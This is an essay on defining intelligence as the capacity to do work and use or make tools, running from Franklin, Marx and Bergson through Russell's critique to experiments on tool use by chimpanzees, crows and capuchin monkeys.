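# Intelligence defined as the capacity to do work and use tools, and the critique of that definition

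## What defining intelligence by work and tools means

One tradition defines intelligence by what a creature or machine gets done, such as the tools it makes, the goals it reaches or the jobs it can take over. Many other definitions are based on mental abilities such as reasoning, learning or understanding. The tradition goes back to eighteenth-century attempts to say what sets human beings apart from animals, and AI companies now use versions of it to describe what they are trying to build.

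Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in a keynote speech in Washington on 28 October 2025 that "AI is not a tool. AI is work," according to NVIDIA's own account of the event. In a fuller transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he explains that spreadsheets and web browsers are tools, like hammers, because people use them. He describes AI as a worker that uses tools itself, as when a coding assistant uses a code editor or the "chauffeur" inside a robotaxi uses the car. Huang was making a point about the size of a market, not offering a theory of the mind, and later in the speech he expressed a rather different view, that "thinking is really what intelligence is all about". Still, people who define intelligence by work and tools are trying to make precise the same idea of a machine that earns its standing by doing work with tools.

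The definition has no single authoritative text, but its versions describe the same process, in which materials, energy and information are turned into a tool or a finished task. A tool then makes the next piece of work easier, or possible at all. A carpenter who needs a hundred boards cut at the same angle can measure each one, or can first spend an hour's work, some scrap wood and a little geometry on a jig, a wooden guide that holds the saw in position. With the jig, each cut takes seconds, and an apprentice can do it. Someone else with the same wood and the same hour might fail to make a working jig. In this tradition, intelligence is whatever accounts for that difference.

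### Work

In physics, work is force times the distance moved in the direction of the force, and its unit is the joule. In ordinary speech it usually means a task that someone completes, and in economics it often means paid labour. An activity can be work in one of these senses but not in another. A parent who cooks dinner completes a task and earns nothing. A night guard earns a full wage for a shift in which nothing happens. Someone who spends an hour pushing a car that won't budge does no work on the car in the physics sense.

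Huang's speech shifted between all three. He said that data centres turn energy into tokens (the numbers AI models use to represent text, images and other data) and that AIs book holidays and write code. From this he concluded that AI's potential market is the world economy, about $100 trillion, whereas the market for software tools had been about $1 trillion. This conclusion follows only if buyers will pay for tasks done by machines on roughly the scale that they pay for human labour.

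Only the physical sense of "work" has a standard unit, the joule, but joules are no use for measuring intelligence. A crane that lifts 1,000 kg by 20 m does 1,000 × 9.81 × 20 joules of work, or about 196 kJ. The engineer who designed the crane did most of the physical work by typing. If a keystroke takes half a newton of force over 4 mm, it does 0.002 joules of work, and 100,000 keystrokes do 200 joules, about a thousandth of a single lift. Counting the energy that the engineer burns doesn't help either. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses 576 kJ over an eight-hour day, enough for nearly three lifts, but it uses almost as much when the person is daydreaming.

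*Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that a mathematician uses less energy in a week than a bomb releases in one second. (This is true of any bomb with more than about 14 kg of TNT, if the mathematician eats 2,000 kilocalories a day.) The essay argues that intelligence depends on how well a system steers energy, not on how much it has.

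In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) defines intelligence in physical terms, as the goal-directed work a system produces per nat of information it irreversibly processes. A nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits, and processing is irreversible when it destroys distinctions, as wiping a memory does. To measure the system's own work, Fagan compares two histories with the same starting conditions, one in which the system acts and one in which it stays passive, and credits the system with the difference in what happens afterward. An onlooker therefore gets no credit for an avalanche, but someone who flips a switch to start a large automated process gets credit for what the process does. A final mathematical step keeps only the part of the difference that bears on the goal.

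This credits the engineer with the lifts that the design made possible. But whoever applies the formula has to choose the goal, because the physics doesn't supply one. A tripwire also scores implausibly high, since it processes about one bit and can set off a great deal of work that somebody wanted done. In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) objects more generally that Fagan's measure counts a system's effect on the world but leaves out the quality of its internal model.

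Djordjevic adds a toy calculation that shows the problem with using energy to measure intelligence. Three learners go through eight rounds of a task. Each round presents two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is noise. A "rule learner" stores the relevant bit, a "lookup table" memorises both, and a "noise memoriser" stores only the noise. Djordjevic assigns each learner the theoretical minimum energy for the information it has to erase. The rule learner and the noise memoriser both use 16 units, but the rule learner gets every answer right while the noise memoriser gets half right, no better than guessing. The lookup table uses the most, 24 units. It matches the rule learner in training but succeeds in only 54% of new environments with varying amounts of noise, while the rule learner succeeds in all of them. The energy figures come from counting erasures, not from laboratory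 measurements, but a toy calculation is enough to make the point.

Djordjevic's own measure divides the useful information a system gains by the work it dissipates in gaining it. *Bits per Joule*, a related proposal, has one score for how much a system learns about its environment per joule and another for how much it can influence that environment per joule. Both proposals move energy to the denominator, which seems to be the right place for it, because a system then scores higher when it uses less energy for the same result.

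### Tools

"Tool" is also ambiguous. It can mean a found object, such as a stone that an animal uses to crack a nut, or a made object, such as a carpenter's jig. In current AI, it usually means ordinary software that a model calls by writing a request in an agreed format. The software carries out the request and returns the result for the model to read. Picking up a stone to crack a nut takes some grasp of what the stone will do, and making a jig takes an idea of an object that doesn't exist yet. Calling a calculator may require only the right format, so we can infer little about one kind of tool use from evidence about another.

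Huang's criterion, that tools are the things people use, doesn't separate tools from workers. He gave Cursor, a coding assistant, as an example of a worker, but he also said that every software engineer at NVIDIA uses it, which makes it a tool as well by his criterion.

In *Jet Planes for the Mind*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2025) challenged the distinction between workers and tools, arguing that any complex software system is already a worker that uses tools. Amazon's website calls one program to work out the tax and another to take the payment, then sends instructions to robots, warehouse staff and drivers. People used to do much of that work. If doing work with tools were enough for intelligence, online checkout software would have been intelligent decades ago. O'Reilly grants that AI does something new, because it can handle more novel situations while Amazon's software follows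 predetermined paths. That looks like the important difference, and neither "work" nor "tool" describes it. O'Reilly also prefers "tool" because a person still starts the AI and judges the result. That reason concerns who chooses the goal, and a system could be very good at reaching goals without choosing any.

Using tools is also a weaker achievement than making them. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia workforce to be dominated by AI agents in a decade* (2026) reported Huang's prediction in March 2026 that AI agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, often over many steps) would use the same engineering software as people do, so companies would license more of it. These agents would be skilled at using tools that other people made. But the distinction between using and making tools is slight for machines, because an agent that writes a working program has made a tool and can run it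 a minute later.

This definition also makes it hard to tell whether the intelligence belongs to the worker or the tool. Once the jig exists, the apprentice cuts boards as accurately as the carpenter. Similarly, a language model can do more when engineers give it memory, internet access and a budget through surrounding software, which they call a harness. According to the LessWrong essay, the model's "intrinsic" intelligence stays about the same, while its "effective" intelligence, the energy and resources it can steer in practice, increases. This distinction is useful but hard to measure, because finished work always depends on both the worker and the tools used.

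### Three versions of the definition

Under the tool-making definition, intelligence is the ability to make and vary tools, including tools for making other tools. The philosopher Henri Bergson gave the best-known version in 1907. Under the goal-based definition, intelligence is the ability to reach goals in many environments, sometimes measured against the resources a system uses. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* counts spears, boats and farms among the things this ability gave humans. Under the paid-work definition, intelligence, or general intelligence in machines, is the ability to do the work people do for pay. OpenAI's charter contains a prominent version of this definition. All three define intelligence by what gets done, so they can be called "work definitions".

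### Definitions and tests

People use definitions of intelligence for different purposes. Bergson was describing a species, a test designer wants to measure intelligence, and a company that writes a definition into its charter is setting a goal. A description can be false, a test can measure the wrong thing, and a goal can be a bad idea even if the definition behind it is clear, so an objection to one use may not apply to the others.

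Arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability, mix these uses together. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that definitions of AGI are often taken for descriptions when they are stipulations that hide choices. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It did not meet those based on psychological test batteries or on the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour.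 Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but the finding that the definitions disagree is much harder to dispute.

One way to settle such disputes is an operational definition, which fixes a term's meaning by the procedure for testing or measuring it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Length, for example, is what one gets by laying a rod end to end. Bridgman accepted the awkward consequence that astronomers, who can't lay rods to a star and have to use light, are strictly speaking measuring something else. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already taken this approach to intelligence in a 1923 magazine article, "Intelligence as the Tests Test It", which defined intelligence as what the tests test. He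 meant this definition as a starting point, so that researchers could first agree on the measurement and then find out what else goes with it.

The standard objection is that a test may not measure intelligence. A school that drilled its pupils on the answers to an IQ test would raise their scores and, by Boring's formula, their intelligence, which hardly anyone believes. A strict operationalist can accept this conclusion, but then can't call one test better than another, since every test defines its own concept. The usual fallback is to treat the score as a measurable but imperfect proxy for intelligence. That's sensible, but it requires some idea of intelligence apart from the test, which the operational definition was supposed to make unnecessary. Definitions based on work have the same problem. A finished tax return is easy to check, but the system that produced it may understand tax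 or may only have copied last year's return.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a more forgiving standard in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Carnap's name for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one was "explication", and he thought the replacement should be judged by how well it serves, since there is no fact about whether it is correct. He gave four tests:

- **Similarity to ordinary use.** The new concept should cover most of the same cases, though not all. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, and they were right to.
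- **Exactness.** There should be clear rules for applying it.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should let people state many general laws. Zoologists can say more that is true of all fish once the whales are out.
- **Simplicity.** Carnap ranked this last, and wanted it only as far as the other three allow.

Work measured in joules fails as a definition of intelligence, although it is exact and simple. It ranks a crane above an engineer and is almost useless for predicting what either could do next.

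### What researchers mean by the word

Carnap's first test needs evidence of how people use the word "intelligence", and a 2025 survey provides some for researchers. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed people in language technology, machine learning, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. They received 303 complete responses, mostly from academics in Europe and North America. When asked which criteria mattered for their own use of the word, 86% chose generalization (handling new types of data and situations), and 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. Fewer (55%) chose goal achievement, the listed criterion closest to a work definition. Most respondents (62%) thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

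The survey didn't offer tool use or paid work as options, so it can't show that researchers reject them, but two other results are suggestive. When asked about their research goals, 58% of respondents chose creating practically useful technology and only 16% chose creating intelligent technology, so many evidently see usefulness and intelligence as different things. Slightly fewer respondents were willing to call agentic AI systems intelligent than non-agentic ones. If they had been judging by work and tools, the reverse would probably have been true, although the agents of late 2024 were not very good at either.

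## The tool-making animal, 1778 to 1907

### Franklin and Johnson

On 7 April 1778 James Boswell told Samuel Johnson, the dictionary-maker, that he liked Benjamin Franklin's definition of man as "a tool-making animal". Johnson objected that many men never made a tool, and that a man without arms couldn't make one.

Johnson had been making fun of definitions more generally. He had just defined a cow in Latin as a horned, four-legged animal that chews the cud, and then objected that a goat chews the cud too and that some cows have no horns. The goat shows that the definition is too broad, and the hornless cow shows that it is too narrow. Johnson's objection to Franklin was only of the second kind, that some humans don't make tools. To seriously weaken Franklin's definition, he needed an example of a nonhuman animal that makes tools, and he didn't offer one.

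People who never make tools refute the claim that every human being makes tools, but not the claim that human beings are a tool-making species, just as a hornless cow doesn't refute the claim that cattle are horned animals. Franklin's defenders could also say that he meant the ability to make tools. Johnson's armless man could work out how to build a jig and tell a carpenter where to cut. He would then have done most of the thinking, so perhaps hands aren't essential to that ability.

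The claim about the species is safer but less useful. It gives no reason to think that someone who makes many tools is more intelligent than someone who makes none. Franklin was also defining human beings, not intelligence, and a trait can be peculiar to humans without being the most important thing about them. Boswell's own definition, "a cooking animal", fits humans about as well.

Franklin seems to have been the first to use the phrase "tool-making animal", according to *Tools Makyth Man*, an article on the boundary between humans and their ancestors. *Tools Makyth Man* adds that defining man was only a philosophical exercise before Darwin. Very few people then suspected that humans had evolved from other animals, so nobody had to decide which ancestors counted as human. Thomas Carlyle, who wrote of man in 1833 that "without tools he is nothing", had no fossils to test the claim against.

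### Marx's architect

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), made Franklin's definition part of a theory of labour. Labour, for Marx, involves the work itself, the material, and the instruments that the worker places between the two. He allowed that some animals use and make instruments "in the germ", but he thought the practice was characteristic of human labour, and cited Franklin. (In a footnote to a later chapter he was less respectful, and called the definition typical of Yankeedom.)

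Marx argued that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect has the building in mind before putting it up. He didn't think skill alone set humans apart, since a spider works much as a weaver does and a bee builds its cells more skillfully than many architects build. In human work, he wrote, the worker's purpose governs the whole job. This takes sustained attention, and the less the worker enjoys the job, the more attention it takes.

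Marx's comparison of the architect and the bee moves the mark of intelligence from the product to the plan. If we judge only by what gets built, a good bee beats a bad architect, but Marx prefers the architect because he plans the building first. This is awkward for anyone who defines intelligence by finished work, because a building doesn't show how its maker arrived at it. Marx makes a related point that labour seems to vanish once the product is finished, and that we think of the cutler when the knife is blunt.

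An observer can learn of a plan from mishaps as well as from a cutler. If a beam is too short, a builder who has the roof in mind will change something else and still end up with a roof, while a creature that is only following a routine will probably carry on as before. Behaviour can therefore give some evidence of planning, but the observer has to watch the work and preferably interfere with it.

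Marx's picture of human work is too simple, though. Potters and novelists often find out what they are making while they make it. A bricklayer working on a hospital has to imagine a straight wall but needn't imagine the whole building. Marx says in the same chapter that a hired labourer works under the capitalist's control. If intelligence lies in having the result in mind, much of the credit for the hospital goes to people who did none of the building.

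By the 1870s archaeologists were finding worked flints alongside the bones of extinct animals, and they took the flints as proof that people had lived at the same time. Joseph Thompson defended this inference in *Implements Of The Stone Age* (1877), arguing that inorganic nature could not turn raw matter into a tool and that only an intelligent creature could. He thought observation had ruled out other animals, because nobody had recorded one making an implement for a special use. Observers have since recorded several animals doing so, which means a tool no longer proves that a human being was there, although it may still be evidence of some intelligence.

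### Bergson's definition

Franklin, Marx and Thompson used tools to say what is special about human beings. Bergson's *Creative Evolution* (1907) uses them to define intelligence itself. Bergson assumes that every living thing has to get what it needs from the material world, and says it can do this by instinct or by intelligence. He warns that he is deliberately drawing the contrast too sharply, because the two are tendencies and every real animal has some of both.

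An animal that acts by instinct uses instruments that are part of its body. One of Bergson's examples is a wasp that stings a cricket in the three nerve centres that control its three pairs of legs. The cricket stays alive but can't move, so the wasp's larvae have fresh meat. An instrument like the sting grows by itself, repairs itself and needs no practice. But it serves one purpose and can't change much unless the species changes.

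An intelligent animal makes its instruments out of lifeless matter. At first these are worse than bodily organs. A flint knife takes effort to make and is awkward to hold. But lifeless matter can take any shape, so a made tool can serve any purpose, and each new tool creates needs that call for more tools. Bergson thinks instinct and intelligence had evenly balanced advantages at first, and that intelligence pulled ahead only late, when it began to build machines for building things. This is why he emphasizes tools that make tools. Unlike an axe, which helps with chopping, a lathe helps with every job that needs a round part, including jobs nobody has thought of yet.

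Bergson concludes that intelligence, in its original form, is "the faculty of manufacturing artificial objects, especially tools to make tools", and the ability to vary what it makes without limit. He adds that if we could put aside our pride, we would call our species *Homo faber*, man the maker, instead of *Homo sapiens*.

Some of Bergson's evidence comes from archaeology, where scholars date the appearance of human beings from the first tools. When they quarrelled over some flint hatchets from a quarry at Moulin-Quignon in northern France, Bergson says, nobody doubted that real hatchets would mean real intelligence. English experts suspected the quarry's workmen of forging them. Bergson also predicts that in thousands of years people will hardly remember our wars, but will speak of the steam engine as we speak of the Bronze Age. Marx had likewise used instruments of labour to tell economic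 periods apart. But the archaeological record is bound to make tools look important, because flint and bronze survive in the ground far better than any trace of songs or conversations. The historian Lewis Mumford later pressed this objection.

The evidence from animals is weaker, because Bergson took it from collections of anecdotes. He ranks apes and elephants just below humans because they occasionally use artificial instruments, and places foxes a little lower because they can recognise a trap. He also grants that there is intelligence wherever there is inference. This would explain why he counts the fox, which makes nothing, but if inference is enough, it is unclear why he defines intelligence by tools.

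Bergson answers that the ability to infer exists for the sake of making things. An animal without a ready-made instrument has to work out how the things around it could solve its problem, so it needs to grasp relations such as cause and effect. Bergson compares this to a schoolboy who knows that the teacher is about to dictate a fraction and draws the line before hearing either number. The boy has the form without the content. Bergson explains that a mind made for practical work can also do pure theory because an empty form can take any content, even content of no practical use. He adds that the essential function of intelligence is to find the way out of a difficulty in any circumstances, which is very close to the goal-based definition.

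Bergson's discussion of plants also contains a reply to Johnson. The sundew catches insects, yet biologists rightly call it a plant. Bergson argues that we should define a living group by the tendency it develops, not by a feature that all its members and no outsiders have. On this principle, neither an armless man nor an ape with a stick refutes the tool-making definition. Bees don't refute it either. But Bergson reports that bees forced to build in the open air invent new and "really intelligent" arrangements, which makes Marx's contrast between bee and architect a matter of degree. However, as Bergson admits for plants, a definition of this kind doesn't settle individual cases.

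Lanzieri (2025), in *Henri Bergson and philosophy as conceptual design*, applies this account to the ethics of AI. He stresses that Bergson sees making tools as something life does, rather than a way to compensate for a weak body, so there is no sharp break between the natural and the artificial. He compares this with a note in which Marx asks for a history of human tools to match Darwin's history of the organs of plants and animals. He also draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that AI can succeed at a task without intelligence, much as a dishwasher washes dishes without understanding anything. The dishwasher is no problem for Bergson's definition, because inventing it took intelligence, but it is as much a problem for the paid-work definition as Amazon's checkout software is.

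### What the toolmaker's mind misses

Bergson argued that the intellect evolved for making things and is therefore bad at understanding life, change and time. People who quote his phrase *Homo faber* often leave out this second point. It makes Bergson the first major critic of his own tool-making definition, half a century before Mumford and the philosopher Hannah Arendt.

According to Bergson, we think most clearly about separate, motionless solids because making things requires material we can treat that way. A carpenter, for example, needs wood that stays put, divides where the saw goes and can become a chair as easily as a table. Bergson says we treat all matter like cloth that we can cut and sew as we like. In the introduction to the 1911 English edition, he says that our logic is above all "the logic of solids". It works very well in geometry, and he thinks it gives us real knowledge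 of lifeless matter, not just a convenient fiction.

Bergson says change is harder for us to think about, because we break it into a series of fixed states. If the thing also changes during one of those states, we break that state into smaller ones, and so on forever, without reaching the change itself. We do the same to living things when we divide a body into cells and then find that each cell is a complicated organism too. We also explain anything new as a rearrangement of what was there before. Bergson concludes that the intellect has "a natural inability to comprehend life".

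Bergson's claim is far too strong. His main practical evidence is that people persist in mistakes about hygiene and teaching even though they soon suffer for them, but people also persist in plenty of mistakes about solid objects. And biologists have learned an enormous amount since 1907 by taking cells apart and studying the pieces, the method Bergson distrusted. He could reply that each discovery has revealed further complexity, but the same is true of discoveries in physics, a subject he thought the intellect was well suited to.

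Bergson's view of novelty is also in tension with his definition of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to vary tools without limit, yet he says that the intellect can't grasp invention and can only reduce it to old elements in a new order. Both claims can be true, since a person can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. But if reasoning only rearranges what we already know, something else must supply what is new in a new tool. Bergson thinks that it comes from the creativity of life in general, in which case intelligence does only part of the work that his definition attributes to it.

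A more durable criticism is that a maker of excellent tools may lack reflection, the ability to examine one's own thinking, and so may never have asked whether the tools were worth making. Bergson doesn't believe that making tools would have produced this ability. Without language, he says, intelligence would probably have stayed fixed on the objects it was working on, as if sleepwalking. People can extend a word from a thing to the memory of it, and then to an idea, whereas an insect's signal, if it has one, stays tied to one thing. Language therefore lets people notice that they have ideas and want to understand things that are of no use to them.

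Bergson also thinks the finished product is the smaller part of what an invention gives us. He tells an old story about the first steam engines, which needed someone to open and close the taps. A boy who was tired of this job supposedly tied the handles to the engine's moving beam with cords, so that the engine worked the taps itself. The altered engine looked only slightly different, but the boy no longer had to watch it all day and could go and play. Bergson uses the story to illustrate the difference between animal and human brains, but it also shows that a measure of output can miss the boy's freedom, since both engines could pump the same amount of water.

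Bergson turns to intuition to make up for the limits of the intellect. By intuition he means instinct that has become "disinterested, self-conscious" and able to reflect on its object. He thinks the wasp knows the cricket's weak points from within, by a kind of sympathy, but knows nothing else. Human intuition would extend this sympathy to life as a whole. As evidence that this is possible, he points to artists, who try to recover the single movement that holds a living figure together, where we ordinarily perceive only an assembly of features.

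### Russell's attack on intuition

Bertrand Russell mocked this view in *The Philosophy of Bergson* (1912), writing that instinct is seen at its best "in ants, bees, and Bergson". He compared Bergson's system to *Sandford and Merton*, an eighteenth-century children's book about a good boy and a bad one, with instinct as the good boy. He repeated the joke in his *History of Western Philosophy* (1945). *Russell Reads Bergson* (Vrahimis, 2019) traces the later habit among analytic philosophers of trying to "overcome" or "eliminate" rival approaches back to Russell's attacks on his contemporaries.

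Russell also had serious arguments. Bergson had said that no series of fixed states could add up to motion. Russell answered that mathematicians already had a good account of continuous motion. In this account, a moving object has a position at every instant, and there is no next instant, because between any two instants there are infinitely many more. Moving, on this account, is just being in different places at different times. Someone may still feel that this leaves out what the passage of time is like, but it shows that the intellect can describe continuous change precisely.

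Two years later, in *Mysticism and Logic*, Russell (1914) challenged the reliability of intuition. People feel they have special insight into those they love, but they are often wrong. They feel the same about themselves, but their friends can easily see vanity and envy that they have missed. Russell argued that instinct works well in familiar surroundings but fails when something new calls for an unfamiliar response.

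Russell's caricature is unfair here, because Bergson had said much the same about instinct. In *Creative Evolution*, instinct is confined to a tiny part of the world, and evolution got past that limit only through intelligence. Bergson calls the two equally fitting solutions to one problem. He says that intuition will never give knowledge comparable to science, and that without intelligence it would have remained mere instinct. He also thinks that only intelligence can look for certain things, though only instinct could find them.

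Bergson still doesn't explain how to tell a good intuition from a bad one. He uses intuition partly to show, with the help of ordinary reasoning, where our usual concepts stop fitting, and other people can check that kind of argument. But he also relies on it for a "vague feeling" of what should replace those concepts, and he offers no way to decide between two philosophers whose feelings differ.

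The wasp example doesn't support Bergson's argument either. He invoked sympathy partly because he thought natural selection couldn't have built such a precise instinct from small accidents, since each new piece would require redesigning the whole. Biologists now see no such obstacle. Bergson himself reports that a related wasp, which paralyses caterpillars, sometimes kills them or only half paralyses them. This is easier to explain if the wasp is following an inherited routine than if it knows the caterpillar from within.

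Russell's objections to intuition don't affect the tool-making definition, and they don't refute all of Bergson's criticism of the intellect. A mind that evolved to make things could well be worse at other kinds of thinking, whether or not anyone has a special faculty that compensates. We have to find out case by case which kinds those are, and Bergson seems to have guessed wrong about continuous motion.

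## Tool use as a test of animals and machines since 1917

### Köhler's chimpanzees

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler ran experiments, whereas Bergson had to rely on anecdotes about clever animals. From 1914 to 1920 Köhler studied a group of chimpanzees on Tenerife, and in 1917 he published the German original of *The Mentality of Apes*. He usually put fruit out of reach, left useful objects nearby and watched what the chimpanzee did.

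In Köhler's most famous experiment, a chimpanzee called Sultan had two bamboo sticks, each too short to reach a banana outside his bars. The thinner stick fitted into the open end of the thicker one. Sultan failed for more than an hour. At one point he used one stick to push the other along the ground until it touched the banana. Köhler called this a "good error" because the stick reached the fruit but could never bring it closer. Köhler put a finger into the open end of a stick in front of Sultan, but the hint had no effect. He gave up and left the keeper to watch.

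About five minutes later the keeper called him back. Sultan had been sitting on a box, half turned away from the bars and playing with the sticks, when he happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed one a little way into the other, jumped up, ran to the bars and began pulling in a banana. When the sticks came apart, he joined them again. He then fetched the rest of the fruit without stopping to eat any.

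Sultan may have joined the tubes by luck, since Köhler points out that chimpanzees are always poking straws and sticks into holes when they play. But luck doesn't explain why Sultan immediately ran to the bars, and later tests make it hard to believe that he had only learned a trick. He joined three tubes to reach more distant fruit, and took the stick apart when its length got in the way. He never tried to join two tubes of the same width. Once, about to join two tubes, he stopped, looked at the other end of the thicker one and dropped them both. Knots in the bamboo had closed both ends of the thicker tube, and when Köhler cut the closed part away, Sultan tried again at once. Another time he had a tube and a board slightly too wide for it, so he chewed one end of the board narrower, checking the fit as he went. That is tool-making in Bergson's sense, because Sultan was changing the material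 to suit a tool that didn't exist yet.

Köhler also recorded what the chimpanzees did badly. Sultan became strangely unsure how to join the tubes if he held them in a narrow X, and so did a female called Chica. Several of the chimpanzees got the idea of piling up boxes to reach high fruit, but they were clumsy at making the pile stand. Grande, the most patient, managed towers of four objects. Rana rarely got beyond two, and Konsul never built anything. Köhler conceded that insects and beavers may produce more perfect structures, but he thought they did so by a much more primitive process. He ranked the chimpanzees above them for much the same reason that Marx ranked bad architects above good bees.

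### Goodall's termite fishers

Jane Goodall called Köhler's book her Bible, according to the University of Auckland's *Life stories of famous problem-solving chimps revealed* (2026). In 1960, at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, she saw wild chimpanzees push grass stems into a termite mound and eat the termites that clung to them. They also stripped leaves off twigs to make them usable. Louis Leakey, the palaeoanthropologist who had sent her there, replied that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human.

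Sultan had already made tools, but in captivity, where a human chose the problems and materials. The chimpanzees at Gombe made tools unprompted. Goodall now had the example Johnson had needed of a nonhuman animal that makes tools.

Leakey's choice arises only if tool-making defines human beings. If it defines intelligence, chimpanzees simply have some intelligence, as Bergson already believed. Someone who still wants a sharp boundary can use the stricter part of Bergson's definition, making tools for making tools, but even that does not clearly exclude every other animal. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of animal tool use by Colbourne and Auersperg (2025), discusses Kanzi, a captive bonobo who learned to make sharp stone flakes by using one stone to break another. Kanzi was still not very good at it after years of practice, whereas people with no training reinvented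 early human techniques within a single session. But Colbourne and Auersperg think the shape of a bonobo's wrist was probably a large part of the problem.

### Betty's hook

New Caledonian crows, which live in the South Pacific, are the only animals besides humans known to make hooks in the wild. They break off a forked twig, trim the joint into a hook and use it to pull food out of holes. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment testing whether two captive crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of meat out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial, after the male had taken the hooked wire, the female, Betty, bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

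The researchers then ran 17 more trials with one straight 9 cm piece of garden wire on top of the tube. Seven didn't count, because a bird dropped the wire into the tube and couldn't get it back. In the other ten, Betty made a hook and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the straight wire. Betty wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape, or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. As far as the researchers knew, her only experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier, and she had never seen anyone bend a wire. In all but one case she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds, which is slightly odd if she already understood that she needed a hook.

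Betty became a textbook example of animal intelligence. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) later reported that wild crows bend tools too. The researchers gave 18 wild-caught birds some plants, and logs with food in drilled holes. The birds made 85 hooked tools, and ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts of some or all of their tools. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled, but one wedged it into a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done with the wire. Betty was caught in the wild as a young bird, so she may have been repeating something she already did with twigs. Wire is softer than a twig, so a tug that slightly curves a twig will bend a wire sharply.

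Rutz and colleagues suggest that the original experiment needed a control in which a straight wire would work. If Betty had bent that wire too, we would know that she bent wires whether or not she needed a hook. Rutz and colleagues don't conclude that she understood nothing.

There is also evidence in Betty's favour. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), Weir and Kacelnik gave her aluminium strips that she had to handle in new ways. She correctly straightened a strip, instead of bending it, on four of the five trials that required this. Colbourne and Auersperg add that wild crows bend the handle of a tool, whereas Betty bent a material that was new to her to make the hook itself. Even if the movement was old, using it this way seems to have been an innovation, though a smaller achievement than inventing the whole procedure in under a minute.

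Rooks may be a better example than Betty. They belong to the crow family and don't use tools to find food in the wild, yet captive rooks have bent wire into hooks. An inherited routine for bending tools is less likely to explain this, although rooks might bend twigs when they build nests.

Hook-bending is also an odd way to rank minds. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, describes research in which children up to the age of five failed the task and most children succeeded only at eight. Hardly anyone would conclude that a crow is more intelligent than a four-year-old who can tell a story about yesterday. Children learn to use tools well before they can invent them, so a child who can use a hook may not think of making one.

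### Trap tubes

An animal can use a tool well without understanding why it works. In 1994 the psychologists Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli tested whether capuchin monkeys had this understanding. They put food in a clear horizontal tube with a trap in the middle of its floor, and the monkeys could push the food out with a stick. The food came out if a monkey pushed from one end, but fell into the trap if it pushed from the other.

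One of the four monkeys learned to get the food reliably. When the researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap was at the top and couldn't catch anything, she still avoided it. She seemed to have learned a rule about putting the stick into the end farther from the food, without understanding that food falls into holes.

The psychologists took an animal's avoidance of a harmless trap as a failure of understanding. This inference is weaker than it looks, because avoiding a harmless trap has no drawback, and even an animal that understands gravity has no reason to change a habit that works. Francisco Silva and colleagues later gave versions of the problem to adult humans, who understand holes perfectly well but also kept avoiding traps that could no longer catch anything.

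The original tube had another problem for apes: it made them push food away, and they much prefer to pull it towards them. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call gave ten great apes a tube in which they could do either. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee avoided the trap only when it worked, as an animal that understood it might. The same three failed when they had to push, so they could apply whatever they knew about traps only when they could pull.

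A more demanding test is to change how the problem looks while keeping the physics the same. Alex Taylor and colleagues reported in 2009 that three of six New Caledonian crows learned to solve a trap tube. All three then solved a problem in which they had to pull food across a table without losing it down a hole, where a rule about the ends of a tube would not have helped. The same crows failed a different variation of the tube, so any understanding they had of holes was inconsistent. In 2013, *New Caledonian crows attend to multiple functional properties of complex tools* still described how far crows understand their tools as unresolved.

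### Wasps, gorillas and a cow

The zoologist and psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan described a digger wasp that used a stone to pound its burrow shut, and wrote that some people would call this behaviour rational. The wasp belongs to the same genus as the caterpillar hunter in Bergson's book. Colbourne and Auersperg explain that later researchers noticed digger wasps all pound in much the same way, whereas chimpanzees vary their tools and methods for getting at termites. The wasp uses a real tool successfully, but this tells us little about how well it would handle a different problem.

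Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, say that a species can evolve skill with tools over many generations, and they compare this with pigeons' ability to find their way home from more than 100 km away. We don't call an individual pigeon clever for doing so, any more than we call a person clever for learning to walk. This usage is reasonable, but it means that the same task can count as intelligent or not depending on how the animal acquired the ability to do it.

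An inherited skill can be flexible. Young New Caledonian crows develop basic stick use without seeing an adult do it, yet they can choose a tool of the right length and use several tools in sequence. Woodpecker finches in the Galápagos also inherit a tendency to use sticks, and five young ones worked out how to lever food upward in an artificial tree trunk, a technique that would be useless in the wild. Colbourne and Auersperg think it is too early to draw a hard line even between insects and birds, because several insects use objects quite flexibly.

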